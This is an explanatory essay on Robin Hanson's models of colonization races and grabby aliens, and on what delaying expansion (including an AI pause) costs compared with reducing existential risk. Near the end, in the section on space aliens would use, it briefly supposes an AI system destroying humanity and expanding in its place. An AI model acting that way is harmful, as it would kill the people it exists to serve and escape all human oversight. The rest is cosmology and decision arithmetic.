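# Robin Hanson on cosmic colonization races, grabby aliens and AI pauses

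## Why a later start in space could cost anything

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who has written since the 1990s about how civilizations might spread through space. He trained in physics and philosophy before earning a doctorate in social science, and was a research associate at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in 2024, according to his George Mason staff page, *Robin D. Hanson*.

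Much of that writing bears on how much it matters when humanity or its successors start settling other stars and galaxies, if they eventually can. Starting later has a cost of delay, which is the share of the achievable future they lose by waiting. But hurrying may raise existential risk, which is the chance of an event that permanently destroys most of the value the future could hold. Extinction would be such an event, as would a collapse from which civilization never recovered, and either could prevent expansion from ever starting.

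Artificial intelligence has made this trade less hypothetical. An AI pause is an enforced halt or slowdown in developing more capable AI, usually meant to be worldwide and temporary. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. If advanced AI will design the starships, a pause also delays their launch.

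### How galaxies slip out of reach

Space is expanding. Gravity holds some galaxies together in groups, such as the Local Group, which has 55 members including the Milky Way, but the distances between groups keep growing. Cosmologists measure the expansion with a scale factor, *a*(*t*), which equals 1 today. Dividing an ordinary distance by the scale factor gives the comoving distance. This is the distance on a grid that expands with the universe, so galaxies keep roughly fixed positions on it.

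Some galaxies are unreachable because a ship can cover only a finite distance on the grid, however long it travels. A ship moving at almost the speed of light crosses about one light-year of ordinary space a year. Once the universe has doubled in size, that light-year is only half a light-year on the grid. The total grid distance the ship can ever cover is the sum of these shrinking steps, ∫ d*t*/*a*(*t*), from now to the end of time. The sum is finite because the expansion is speeding up; if it were slowing down, the sum would grow without limit. In the long run, lengths will double about every 12 billion years, so each 12-billion-year stretch of travel will add half as much grid distance as the one before. If the universe were already expanding at that rate, the total would be 12/ln 2, or 17.3 billion light-years. It is currently expanding somewhat faster, which lowers the total slightly.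 The philosopher Toby Ord calculates 16.5 billion in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), and the physicist S. Jay Olson gets 16.6 billion from slightly different inputs in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022).

That sphere is the reachable universe. Ord estimates that it holds roughly 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5% of those now observable. Galaxies more than 14.4 billion light-years away already recede faster than light, but a fast enough ship could still reach some of them.

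Each year of waiting takes about one light-year off the radius *R*. Volume goes with the cube of the radius, so the share of it that disappears is three times the share of the radius:

3 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1 / 5.5 billion per year.

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion. That amounts to three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. The proportion is still tiny, and Ord's figures for longer delays show that it stays small for a very long time.

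| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | everything outside the Local Group |

Slower ships greatly reduce the matter a civilization can reach, but they barely change the fraction it loses with each year of delay. A craft that sustains a fraction *f* of light speed reaches *f* times as far, so at a tenth of light speed a civilization gets a thousandth of the matter. The radius of its reachable sphere also shrinks *f* times as fast, so the loss is still about 3/*R* a year. Ord trusts this result down to roughly 2% of light speed. Below that, it depends on how galaxies are distributed around the starting point.

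The figures are based on a constant density of dark energy, the unknown form of energy behind the accelerating expansion of the universe. The expansion is still accelerating, as Lea reports in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (2026), but Turyshev's *Dark Energy After DESI DR2* (2026) describes a mild mismatch between the constant-density model and recent data. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) also reports that the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey do not quite fit the leading theory. How much this matters depends on *w*, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, which is −1 if dark energy is constant. Ord expects roughly similar limits for any fixed value between −1 and −1/3. Above −1/3, the reachable universe has no edge. Below −1, expansion tears everything apart on a definite date, so waiting could mean a large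 loss.

### Bostrom's argument from astronomical waste

The best-known discussion of the tradeoff between speed and safety is an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thanks Hanson among others for comments. It starts from a different kind of loss, the energy that stars are now giving off unused.

Bostrom counts only the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies around our own, which he estimates has about 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. At that rate, each star could support 10²⁵ simulated minds, for a total of 10³⁸ across the supercluster. If each mind lives for about a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives. That is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹. He also gives an estimate for readers who doubt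 that a simulated mind is a life. It assumes 10 billion biological humans around each star, or 10²³ people at a time, and a loss of more than 10¹³ potential lives per second of delay.

On these numbers alone, bringing colonization forward by one second would do more good than almost any act of charity, so speed seems to matter most. Bostrom acknowledges this but reaches the opposite conclusion, because galaxies last for billions of years while any delay people can realistically influence lasts for years or decades. He claims that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years, and that for a standard utilitarian, reducing that risk is "priority number one, two, three and four". The figure can be reconstructed by assuming that the resources would stay usable for *T* years, so that a delay of *D* years wastes a share *D*/*T* of them. If *T* is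 only one billion, the low end of "billions", a 1% loss corresponds to a delay of 10 million years.

The exchange rate in this last step doesn't depend on the vast counts of lives, because they multiply what a delay wastes and what a catastrophe destroys by the same factor, and so cancel. Someone who thinks 10³⁸ is wrong by twenty orders of magnitude can still accept the exchange rate.

Ord's geometry gives a slower rate of loss, with 1% of the reachable volume disappearing in about 50 million years. A civilization that starts late could lose both the unused time that Bostrom counts and the unreachable space that Ord counts. Suppose it lives on starlight, and the stars burn out on a fixed date. Its total harvest then grows with the fourth power of the radius *R* it reaches (three powers for volume, one for time), so a year's delay loses about 4/*R* of the harvest instead of 3/*R*, which barely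 changes the answer. The lost starlight may not matter much. Ord points out that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass. A civilization that could use black holes would lose little from the stars that burned before it arrived.

### The break-even rule

Both calculations feed the same test. Call *P* the chance that expansion eventually happens if nobody waits, and *V* the value of the future if it does. Waiting raises the chance to *P* + *r*, where *r* is the existential risk removed, and lowers the value to (1 − *s*)*V*, where *s* is the share of the future lost. Waiting is better when

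(*P* + *r*)(1 − *s*) > *P*, which is the same as *r* > *Ps*/(1 − *s*).

Because no probability can exceed 1, this always holds if *r* > *s*, so a delay is worthwhile if the risk it removes exceeds the share of the future it loses. When survival is far from certain, a smaller risk reduction is enough, such as about half of *s* at *P* = 50%.

With *s* at one part in 5.5 billion per year, even an extremely small benefit would justify a pause. Suppose that superintelligence could arrive today, that a pause held it back until 2040, and that every year of pause delayed the first launch by a year. The cosmic loss would be 14 parts in 5.5 billion, and the pause would make up for it by reducing the chance of catastrophe by about one in 390 million. Ord observes that waiting could also lead to better spacecraft or a better civilization in each galaxy it reaches. A gain of one part in 5 billion in either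 would justify a year's delay. For speed, about a third of that gain would actually be enough, because reachable volume grows with the cube of speed.

The arithmetic shows that, without rivals for space, receding galaxies are a negligible reason to hurry. It doesn't show that any particular pause is a good idea. The *r* in the rule is a net figure, so a pause that lowers the danger from AI but leaves people exposed for longer to nuclear war or engineered pandemics may have a small or negative *r*. If *r* is negative, waiting raises the overall risk as well as losing galaxies.

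### What the rule takes for granted

The calculation assumes that value adds up across space, so that a billion settled galaxies are worth a billion times as much as one. Relaxing this assumption mostly reduces the loss from delay. If each extra galaxy adds less value than the last, losing a few at the far edge matters little, while a catastrophe at home would still destroy everything. Olson also questions whether the far regions are worth having at all. At close to light speed, seven eighths of the final volume would be too far away for its colonies ever to send a signal home, and a civilization that cared only about events in its home galaxy would gain nothing from them. But delay shrinks the inner region in the same proportion, so the share lost per year is still 3/*R*.

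At a discount rate of 1% a year, postponing the whole future by a year loses 1% of its value, 55 million times the loss from receding galaxies. Bostrom accepts that the waste would still be enormous with some discounting, but his exchange rate, in which cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, would not hold at 1% a year. Ord defends a rate of zero in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. People discount future money partly because those who receive it will be richer, which is no reason to discount wellbeing itself. People may also want their own treats sooner, but experiments suggest that they are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefit goes to someone else.

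The rule also counts people who do not exist yet. Bostrom noted in 2003 that a utilitarian concerned only with existing people should put more weight on speed, since they will die if the technology comes too late. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) adopts that standpoint. If people have 40 years left on average and would have perhaps 1,400 after a successful launch of superintelligence, launching at once gives them a higher life expectancy than never launching, unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds about 97%. When waiting makes the launch safer, the best delay in that model is typically a few years at most. A life expectancy of 40 years at constant risk means that about one person in 40 dies in each year of waiting. That proportion is more than a hundred million times the share of reachable galaxies lost in a year. These deaths are a serious argument against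 delay, independent of any loss of galaxies.

Whether a later start loses any value depends on whether the end of history is delayed too. Ord treats a delay as shifting humanity's whole trajectory later in time. If history ends on a fixed date, a delay of *δt* replaces that much time at the final level of value, *v*τ, with the same amount at today's level, *v*₀, and so loses about (*v*τ − *v*₀)*δt*. If the end moves with progress, the delay instead adds *v*₀*δt*. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) gives examples of both. The sun will burn out on a fixed date, whereas a technology that brings extinction soon after its discovery arrives later if everything else does. Cosmic expansion also runs on a fixed schedule, but it matters only to a civilization that lasts long enough to be limited by it.

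Hanson's work challenges the two remaining assumptions. The first is that nobody else wants the space. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that the larger the region, the less certain it is that others will not have colonized parts of it first. Olson, who models a single civilization for simplicity, thinks collisions with others may be quite likely. Hanson's 2021 model includes such rivals. The second assumption is that the delay ends. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of a global ban on advanced AI, propose a treaty of unlimited duration, though Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence built eventually. In arguing against an AI pause, Hanson takes seriously the chance that it would never lift. A permanent halt that kept humanity on Earth could no longer be counted under *s* as a small yearly loss. It would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition,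 which includes anything that permanently and drastically curtails the potential of intelligent life from Earth.

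## 1998: how a colonization race uses up the cosmic commons

Rivals for space could also come from Earth. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson models colonists who spread out from one home world and compete for the cosmic commons, the unclaimed resources in space that go to whoever arrives first. He announced the paper on an email list in March 1998 and dated a fuller version July 1. In a March 1999 email titled *Burning Cosmic Commons*, he reported that *Icarus*, a planetary science journal, had invited him to revise and resubmit the paper. He was still citing it as a working paper in 2008.

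Earlier writers had mostly guessed at the motives of alien civilizations. Some thought that life fills every niche it can reach. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman thought that aggressive civilizations destroy themselves, which would leave only slow expanders. Hanson wanted a prediction that did not depend on such guesses, so he based it on a selection effect. If colonists differ in how fast they spread, the ones at the front after a long time will be the fast ones, even if most colonists preferred to settle down and were left behind.

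Hanson's argument requires colonists' values to vary or be able to change, and colonies to be independent enough to act on them. It also requires that nobody can travel faster than light and that the expansion lasts long enough for faster colonists to pull ahead of slower ones. Hanson calls a place where a colony can grow, such as a star system, an "oasis", and a probe that founds a colony a "seed". He assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in an uncolonized oasis, and that it goes to the first seed to land there. To keep the mathematics manageable, he also assumes that technology has stopped improving and, in most of the paper, that all oases are alike.

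### How selection sets the speed

A colony that has grown for *s* years has resources *R* left after paying for its launch site. Each seed costs *C*, so the colony can launch *R*/*C* of them. Dust, cosmic rays and breakdowns destroy many on the way, and *A* is the number a colony must launch for one to survive on average. The number it delivers is therefore

*G* = *R* / (*C* · *A*).

If the seeds fly a distance *x* at speed *v*, a generation takes *T* = *s* + *x*/*v* years and the lineage advances at an average speed *x*/*T*. At the leading edge of the wave, all the oases ahead are empty, so every surviving seed finds one to settle. Colonists there choose how long to grow, how far and fast to fly, and how tough to make their seeds. Hanson looks for the choices that maximize *x*/*T* while keeping *G* at 1 or more.

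A lineage dies out if *G* is below 1 and multiplies if *G* is above 1. A multiplying lineage has a surplus that it could trade for speed, by launching slightly sooner or aiming slightly farther. If some of its members make that trade and their *G* stays above 1, they also multiply, but farther out, and become the new front. This can continue until *G* equals 1 and there is no surplus left to trade. At that point, on average, only one of the seeds that a colony launches will found another colony, even if it launches trillions.

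As an invented example, suppose a seed lands with resources worth one new seed and spends ten years setting up. It then doubles its resources every year for 40 years, enough to launch about a trillion seeds, after which growth drops to one doubling a decade. If each light-year of travel destroys half of the remaining seeds, a trillion seeds can cross 40 light-years with one expected survivor. At half the speed of light, the crossing takes 80 years. Each generation advances 40 light-years in 130 years, so the front moves at about 31% of light speed.

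Because losses compound with distance, tougher seeds are worth far more. Suppose engineers halve the mortality rate, so that half of the seeds die every two light-years instead of every one. *A* then becomes its square root, and a seed's chance of surviving the trip rises from one in a trillion to one in a million. A million of these seeds are worth a trillion plain ones, so a racer would spend up to a million times as much on each. If engineers halve the rate again, a thousand seeds are enough. The exact ratios assume a constant risk per light-year, but they show how a race could absorb almost any amount of wealth, because a colony at the front that spends on anything besides growth and seeds falls behind one that doesn't.

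### When a racer should leave home

Colonies can spread faster by waiting before they launch than by launching as early as possible. In the example, every doubling adds one light-year of range, so the best time to launch is when the average number of doublings per year since landing is highest. This happens after 50 years, when the colony has made 40 doublings, an average of 0.8 a year. Until then, each extra year of waiting adds a full doubling and raises the average, but later years add only a tenth of a doubling each and lower it. A colony that left after 30 years would have made only 20 doublings, and its front would move at 29% of light speed instead of 31%.

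Hanson proves two general versions of this. In Result 2, mortality per unit of distance is constant, and colonists at the leading edge don't launch until local growth has started to slow. Result 9 doesn't assume constant mortality. It applies to a traveling wave far from its origin, meaning a pattern of colonization that keeps its shape as it moves. Colonists in this wave launch seeds only when growth at the oasis is slowing, and land them only when mortality is rising.

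Hanson infers that, to the extent that the first colonists follow the same strategies, they should not leave the solar system "in earnest" until growth here slows. So far growth has mostly sped up, so by his reasoning it is far too early to leave. In his 2008 book chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, he estimates that the early human population doubled every 250,000 years and farming populations every thousand years, while the industrial economy doubles every 15 years. He thinks another such jump is possible this century, to a doubling every two weeks.

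Launching early therefore has little value in itself, even to someone who cares only about winning. The results support launching late but not growing slowly, because the colony in the example gains from waiting by continuing to grow. If the delay also stopped its growth, its whole schedule would slip, and a rival that kept growing would get ahead.

They are also weakest at the start of the process, when any decision to delay would have to be made. Hanson ends the paper by saying that risk aversion and technological change are especially important then, and that he has modeled neither. Better technology would probably strengthen the case for waiting, since later ships could overtake earlier ones, but risk aversion might weaken it, because a few early colonies would insure against a disaster at home.

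### What the wildfire leaves

Behind the front, colonists whose seeds landed late or went astray find many oases taken. They stay longer at each oasis, launch more seeds and settle for poorer sites. If they keep their ancestors' preferences, though, they still want to catch up, so they move on as soon as they can. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns up the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

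Racing colonists would use up the resources that let a new colony grow fast and leave those that support only slow growth. In Hanson's example, if seeds grew faster on comets than on asteroids, the wave would leave behind systems with plenty of asteroids and few comets. In the invented example, the cutoff is 0.8 doublings a year, so a racer would ignore a resource that took two years to double the racer's capital, however large the resource was. Collecting most of a star's light, or mining the star itself, might well be too slow. Hanson used this to argue that a colonization wave could once have passed through our region and left it looking almost untouched.

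Hanson never estimates how much of the commons the race uses up. His equations are consistent with racers consuming most of the useful matter in a galaxy or a millionth of it. Slower colonists could also come afterwards and live on what the racers leave. In 1998 he called these later waves perhaps the most serious omission from his analysis. In the 1999 email he expected life to fill everything eventually, but later than a naive calculation would suggest.

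The 2008 chapter adds that a racer can leave a few colonists behind while barely weakening its position, so selection acts only weakly against doing so. Even if this happened at only a few oases, the colonists who stayed would soon resettle the neighborhood, and the region would go from "dead and empty to lively and full". Hanson assumes that a developed oasis can easily repel invaders, so whoever stays first keeps it. The contents of most of the colonized universe would then depend on fairly arbitrary habits of the racers who had passed through. In this version, much of the stakes lie in who inherits the space and what values they hold.

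Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now. He says he is neither praising this future nor warning against it, and he does not argue that the race is waste that somebody should prevent.

### Would racers have to burn much?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, questioned the model within days of its announcement. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Dai (1998) suggested that neighbors with a common ancestry might respect each other's claims, so that only the borders between such groups would be competitive. Each group would concentrate its resources there, and the interiors might stay relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that this would last but agreed that settling the question would take a model. The dispute depends partly on whether relatives keep the same values over many generations. If their values diverge, new borders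 keep appearing inside the old ones. Hanson conceded in another email that it was unclear how much self-replicating probes would mutate. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi points out that AI systems could use digital error correction to preserve complicated values indefinitely, which would remove much of the variation that selection depends on.

A civilization with other goals might also keep up by imitating the racers. If it wanted to fill space with happy lives, it could expand as fast as anyone until there was nothing left to claim, then start using what it held. A probe that can build a colony already carries a lot of information, so instructions for afterwards would add almost nothing to its weight. If they slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after traveling ten billion light-years. The gap would eventually grow large enough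 to matter if space were endless, but the reachable universe is too small for that.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the general idea, known as the strategy-stealing assumption, in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025). He thinks it could fail against "locusts", agents who want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. Suppose burning a whole galaxy made the trip to the next one 1% faster. Locusts would burn it, and anyone who wanted the galaxy for something else would have to burn it too or fall behind. Carlsmith leaves open whether physics allows such trade-offs.

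In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) finds that putting more resources into speed soon adds little. If a civilization can turn matter entirely into energy, and puts a fraction *f* of its resources into the probes and the rest into launching them, the probes travel at √(1 − *f*²) times the speed of light. Spending half on launching gives 87% of light speed, 90% gives 99.5%, and 99% adds only another half a percentage point. That half point still wins a race, because over a billion light-years the probe arrives about five million years sooner. But collisions with dust and gas limit how fast a probe can usefully go, and Sandberg calculates that reaching that limit would take very little compared with the resources within reach.

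Sandberg also doubts that there would be enough generations for selection to have much effect. He and Stuart Armstrong had earlier described how a civilization could use a small part of one solar system to send probes directly to every reachable galaxy, then repeat the process within each galaxy to reach its stars. Crossing the Milky Way in hops of 40 light-years takes about 2,500 generations, compared with one or two under this scheme. Hanson's 2008 chapter assumes that no seed can reliably and rapidly travel a million light-years in one voyage. If Armstrong and Sandberg are right about what probes can do, that assumption is false and most of the selection would not happen.

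A race could still be wasteful without many generations. Sandberg notes that once everyone's probes are at the speed limit, each extra probe gives its sender another chance of landing first. In a textbook contest where two equal groups share a prize in proportion to what they spend, each spends a quarter of the prize's value, so together they waste half. Ten equal groups waste 90%. Colonization would resemble this only if sending ever more probes kept improving a group's odds. Sandberg does not expect speed alone to consume significant resources, and his case on the physics is stronger than anything in the 1998 paper, which contains no energy budget.

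### Dividing the oases before departure

Racers hurry because an unclaimed oasis belongs to whoever lands first. In 1998, Dai suggested to Hanson that colonists could divide up the oases before leaving home, so that each could develop its share at its own pace. Hanson's reply, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), mostly discusses enforcement. Without property rights the wave already moves at the fastest sustainable speed, so rights that had any effect would slow it down, and cheats could get ahead of the wave. Hanson calls these cheats "sooners", after the settlers who entered Oklahoma before its land was legally open. The resources needed to catch them grow roughly exponentially with their lead. In the earlier example, each extra light-year of range doubles the number of seeds a pursuer has to launch. Hanson added that he had not modeled a world with enforceable rights.

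In the 2008 chapter, he says rules could still be enforced as long as the region around Earth is growing or innovating rapidly, because later and richer expeditions could overrun anyone who broke them. As growth slows, later expeditions lose that advantage, and once enough colonists with different aims are far enough away, "the competition genie would be out of the bottle." Combined with Results 2 and 9, this means that home starts to lose its power to punish racers as its growth slows, just when they do best to leave. An agreement would have to be in place before then.

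Sandberg wants early rules too, even though he expects fast colonization to waste little. He warns that bad rules, or none, could cause major waste once colonies are too far apart to coordinate. He helped develop the hypothesis that resources will be worth most in the very distant future, when a colder universe will allow far more computing with the same energy. If that is right, colonies that used their resources early because they feared conflict could get 10³⁰ times less computing from them.

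Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists three conditions that could stop competition from producing a future almost nobody would have chosen: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. A defensive advantage would not be enough in Hanson's 2008 scenario, where defenders already have one and colonists still race because they are competing for space that nobody yet holds. That leaves some form of agreement or central authority, but Assadi cautions that trying to suppress competition could create serious risks of its own. The dangers of central control are a large part of Hanson's later case against an AI pause.

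Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about agreement where all sides lose from the race, since they would generally prefer to keep the resources that racing destroys. Locusts are an exception because they value burning the resources for its own sake. There would be fewer locusts to deal with if the agreement were made early, before selection or design had produced any.

A delay that made such an agreement more likely could easily be worthwhile. Waiting 100 years loses about one part in 55 million of the reachable galaxies. If an unregulated race would waste 1% of the future, the delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of preventing that waste by more than one in 550,000. If the race would waste only a millionth, the chance has to rise by almost two percentage points, which is a large effect to expect from waiting alone. The case for delay on these grounds therefore depends heavily on how much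 a race would waste, which Hanson did not estimate. It also requires that people use the time to negotiate.

Everyone able to launch would also have to wait. Sandberg shows that an open race between groups from the same planet often favors waiting, since again a tiny gain in speed makes up for a year's delay. In one of his examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources launches at once and covers 200 light-years in 240 years. A poorer group, which would take 361 years if it launched directly, first gathers resources from nearby stars and arrives in 214. But if both groups wait for mature technology and then launch openly, the richer one wins everything. The poorer group may therefore do best by leaving early and in secret, and a voluntary delay would give it the opportunity. An agreement made on Earth also wouldn't bind a civilization that started somewhere else.

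## 2021: grabby aliens and the price of arriving later

Hanson, Martin and colleagues argue in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) that alien rivals probably exist, and estimate when humanity's descendants would meet them. They call a civilization "grabby", or loud, if it expands fast, lasts, visibly changes the space it holds and keeps new civilizations from arising there. Quiet civilizations don't expand this way, and neither does humanity now. No one has seen a grabby civilization. The evidence for them is that humanity seems to have appeared surprisingly early in the history of the universe.

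### Why humanity looks early

The argument starts from a model that the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. Life has to pass through a series of steps to get from dead matter to civilization, and some may be hard, meaning they would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. Carter's candidates for hard steps, according to *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026), included the origin of the genetic code and the last breakthrough in the development of the brain.

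Suppose a hard step takes *a* years on average and the planet has only *T* years. The chance of completing the step in time is then about *T*/*a*. For *n* hard steps that have to happen in order, the chance is about

*Tⁿ* / (*n*! · *a*₁ · *a*₂ · … · *a*ₙ).

The difficulty of the steps determines how rare success is, but the chance of completing *n* hard steps always grows as the *n*th power of the time available. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a civilization.

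About 95% of stars will outlast the sun, and some will last 2,000 times as long. Hanson and his colleagues' website, Grabby Aliens, gives the average star's lifetime as over five trillion years, while the universe is only 13.8 billion years old. If planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life, nearly all civilizations should appear in the distant future. They combine the power law with estimates of when stars form and how long their planets last. In nearly every version of this model where some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humanity is among the first 1% of civilizations to appear. Even if no planet lasts longer than 10 billion years, humanity is among the first 11%, assuming six hard steps.

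One possible answer is that planets around small stars are uninhabitable, perhaps because of stellar flares or because one side of the planet always faces the star. Hanson and colleagues think this assumes too readily that advanced life must follow a path like Earth's. For example, many planets seem to be covered in ocean, and most of these problems would hardly affect life there.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" proposes a deadline for new civilizations to arise. If grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, no new ones can arise after that, so the trillions of years in which small stars might have produced them are irrelevant to whether humanity is early. Humanity's date is then unremarkable among the civilizations that arise before the deadline. This is a selection effect, as in the 1998 paper, but here it determines which civilizations can appear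 at all.

### Counting the steps on Earth

Carter's model also offers a way to estimate *n*. On the rare planets that complete every hard step in time, the hardest steps take no longer on average than the others, because a planet where one of them took much longer would have run out of time. The completion dates are distributed like *n* points chosen at random in the planet's habitable period. They divide it into *n* + 1 intervals, including the time left at the end, all with the same average length.

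Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years. Complex life can survive here for about another 1.1 billion years, which is the interval left over at the end. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which gives the first interval if the origin of life was a hard step. Each interval yields an estimate:

5.4 / (*n* + 1) = 1.1, so *n* ≈ 3.9

5.4 / (*n* + 1) = 0.4, so *n* ≈ 12.5.

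The gap between the answers is unsurprising because a single random interval can easily be several times shorter or longer than average. The date of life's origin is also uncertain, and varying the first interval from 0.2 to 0.8 billion years lowers the second estimate from 26 to 5.7. Hanson and colleagues settle on a power of 6, with a plausible range of 3 to 12. They consider 6 conservative, partly because their model applies the power law to galaxy-sized regions, where the power tends to be higher than on a single planet.

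### Fitting the rest of the model

The power is the first of three parameters. The second sets how often grabby civilizations are born. Hanson and colleagues assume that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby within about ten million years, and that nothing about its place and time is unusual for such a birth. Today's date then works as a random draw from the birth dates of grabby civilizations. They argue that the date counts as evidence even if humanity never expands. Similarly, a visitor to a strange planet who can tell that a jump would reach 1.3 meters learns something about the planet's gravity without jumping.

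The third parameter is the speed of expansion, which Hanson and colleagues estimate from the absence of visible aliens. In their simulations, grabby civilizations already fill a third to a half of the universe at their average birth date, and any volume visible from Earth would probably look much larger than the full moon. Astronomers have seen nothing of the kind, which may be because these civilizations arrive soon after their light does. If one starts a billion light-years away and expands at half the speed of light, its light arrives a billion years before it does. At 90% of light speed, the gap shrinks to about 110 million years, so few observers live at a time when they could see it coming. On this reasoning, speeds below a third of light speed are very unlikely, and Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light.

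The simulation places possible civilizations at random points in space, with birth dates that follow the power law, and deletes any born inside a volume an earlier civilization has taken. The survivors expand until they meet. In the results, grabby civilizations already hold 40 to 50% of the universe, and each ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Humanity's descendants would meet a grabby civilization in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

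The model also limits how common quiet civilizations can be. Humanity could expect even one other quiet civilization in the whole history of the Milky Way only if quiet civilizations outnumbered grabby ones by more than 10,000 to one. Its own chance of becoming grabby would then be below one in 10,000, unless humanity is unusual.

The 2021 model assumes that civilizations visibly change the regions they take and lose them only to each other. This rules out Hanson's 1998 idea of a colonization wave that passed Earth unnoticed. If waves left planets free to produce new civilizations, there would be no deadline for new ones to appear, and the model could not explain why humanity is early. Hanson's 2008 chapter partly reconciles the two pictures, because some of the colonists it describes stay behind.

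### What waiting costs when there is a rival

Hanson and colleagues don't calculate a cost of delay. The estimates below use their model, but the inference is not theirs.

Suppose a rival starts at a comoving distance *D* and both sides expand at the same speed *s*, measured as a fraction of light speed. If they start together, they meet halfway, at *D*/2. If humanity starts *t* years late, the rival is *st* light-years closer by then, and the two sides split the remaining gap. The border moves back by *st*/2, so humanity loses a share *st*/*D* of its radius. With similar rivals in every direction, it loses about three times that share of its volume:

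share lost ≈ 3*st*/*D*.

*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) gives a distance on the order of a billion light-years for the expanding civilizations in Olson's models. If *D* is one billion light-years and *s* is 0.5, a ten-year delay loses 15 parts in a billion. Without rivals, the same delay would lose about 2 parts in a billion as galaxies recede out of reach.

The galaxy counts in the 2021 paper give other distances. At the paper's assumed galaxy density, a sphere containing 100,000 galaxies is about 460 million light-years across, and one containing 30 million is about 3 billion. Neighboring spheres of equal size have centers one diameter apart, so these diameters can be used as values of *D*.

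The share lost can also be calculated as 3*t*/2*T*, where *T* is the number of years from now until the two sides would meet. This holds at any speed, even if the rival has already started. The formula somewhat overstates the loss, because *T* is the time until humanity meets its first neighbor and the others are farther away.

| Assumption | Loss from waiting ten years (parts per billion) |
|---|---|
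| No rivals | 2 |
| 30 million galaxies each, at half of light speed | 5 |
| First contact in 2 billion years | 7.5 |
| Rivals 1 billion light-years away, at half of light speed | 15 |
| 100,000 galaxies each, at half of light speed | 33 |
| First contact in 200 million years | 75 |

A two-dimensional diagram in the paper shows civilizations only about 160 million light-years apart, again expanding at half the speed of light. That spacing would raise the loss to about 90 parts in a billion, though a two-dimensional universe is only a rough guide to the real one.

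Rivals therefore multiply the loss from a short delay by somewhere between 3 and 50, but the loss is still tiny. If a ten-year delay loses 15 parts in a billion, it is worthwhile if it cuts existential risk by one in 67 million. If it loses 90 parts, it has to cut the risk by one in 11 million. Rivals matter much more for very long delays. If contact would come in a billion years, the rival's front would reach a civilization's home by the time it had waited two billion. Without rivals, the civilization would still have more than half of its reachable galaxies after that wait.

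### Space that aliens would use

If humanity has alien rivals, they will take the space it loses by waiting. Suppose their use of that space is worth a fraction *v* of what humanity's would have been. A delay lets them take a thin shell at the border, so the loss is only 1 − *v* of the shell's value. If humanity goes extinct, they eventually take everything it would have held, and the loss is again 1 − *v* of the value. Both losses are scaled by the same factor, so their ratio and the break-even reduction in risk stay the same.

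If *v* is 0.9, a ten-year delay loses 1.5 parts in a billion instead of 15, and extinction loses a tenth of the future's value instead of all of it. Cutting extinction risk by 15 parts in a billion still makes up for the delay. If aliens would do as well as humanity, neither loss matters on a cosmic scale, although extinction would still kill everyone alive then. If they would fill space with suffering, *v* is negative and both losses grow.

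The cancellation depends on who takes over the space if humanity goes extinct. Aliens would reach some of it later than humanity would have, which makes extinction slightly worse relative to delay. A larger exception arises if an AI system destroys humanity and then expands in its place. The cosmic loss would then depend on what the AI did with the space, and the value of alien civilizations would matter only at the border between their territory and the AI's.

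### How likely the rivals are

The case for grabby civilizations is weaker if there were no hard steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that the major evolutionary transitions had to wait for changes in Earth's environment, such as rising oxygen, and that humans evolved relatively quickly once conditions allowed. If so, long-lived planets might produce civilizations about as quickly as Earth did, instead of trillions of years later, and humanity would look much less early.

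Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* (2025) that the transitions are spaced fairly evenly, at intervals similar to the time Earth has left. This pattern is expected if there were hard steps, but looks like a coincidence otherwise. He grants that any particular transition might have been delayed until conditions were right. He also objects that if civilizations like ours are common, something must stop almost all of them from expanding, and that obstacle still lies ahead of us. Rivals would then be scarce, and the loss from delay would fall toward what it would be with no rivals. Humanity's own chance of expanding would also be low, so an even smaller reduction in risk would justify waiting.

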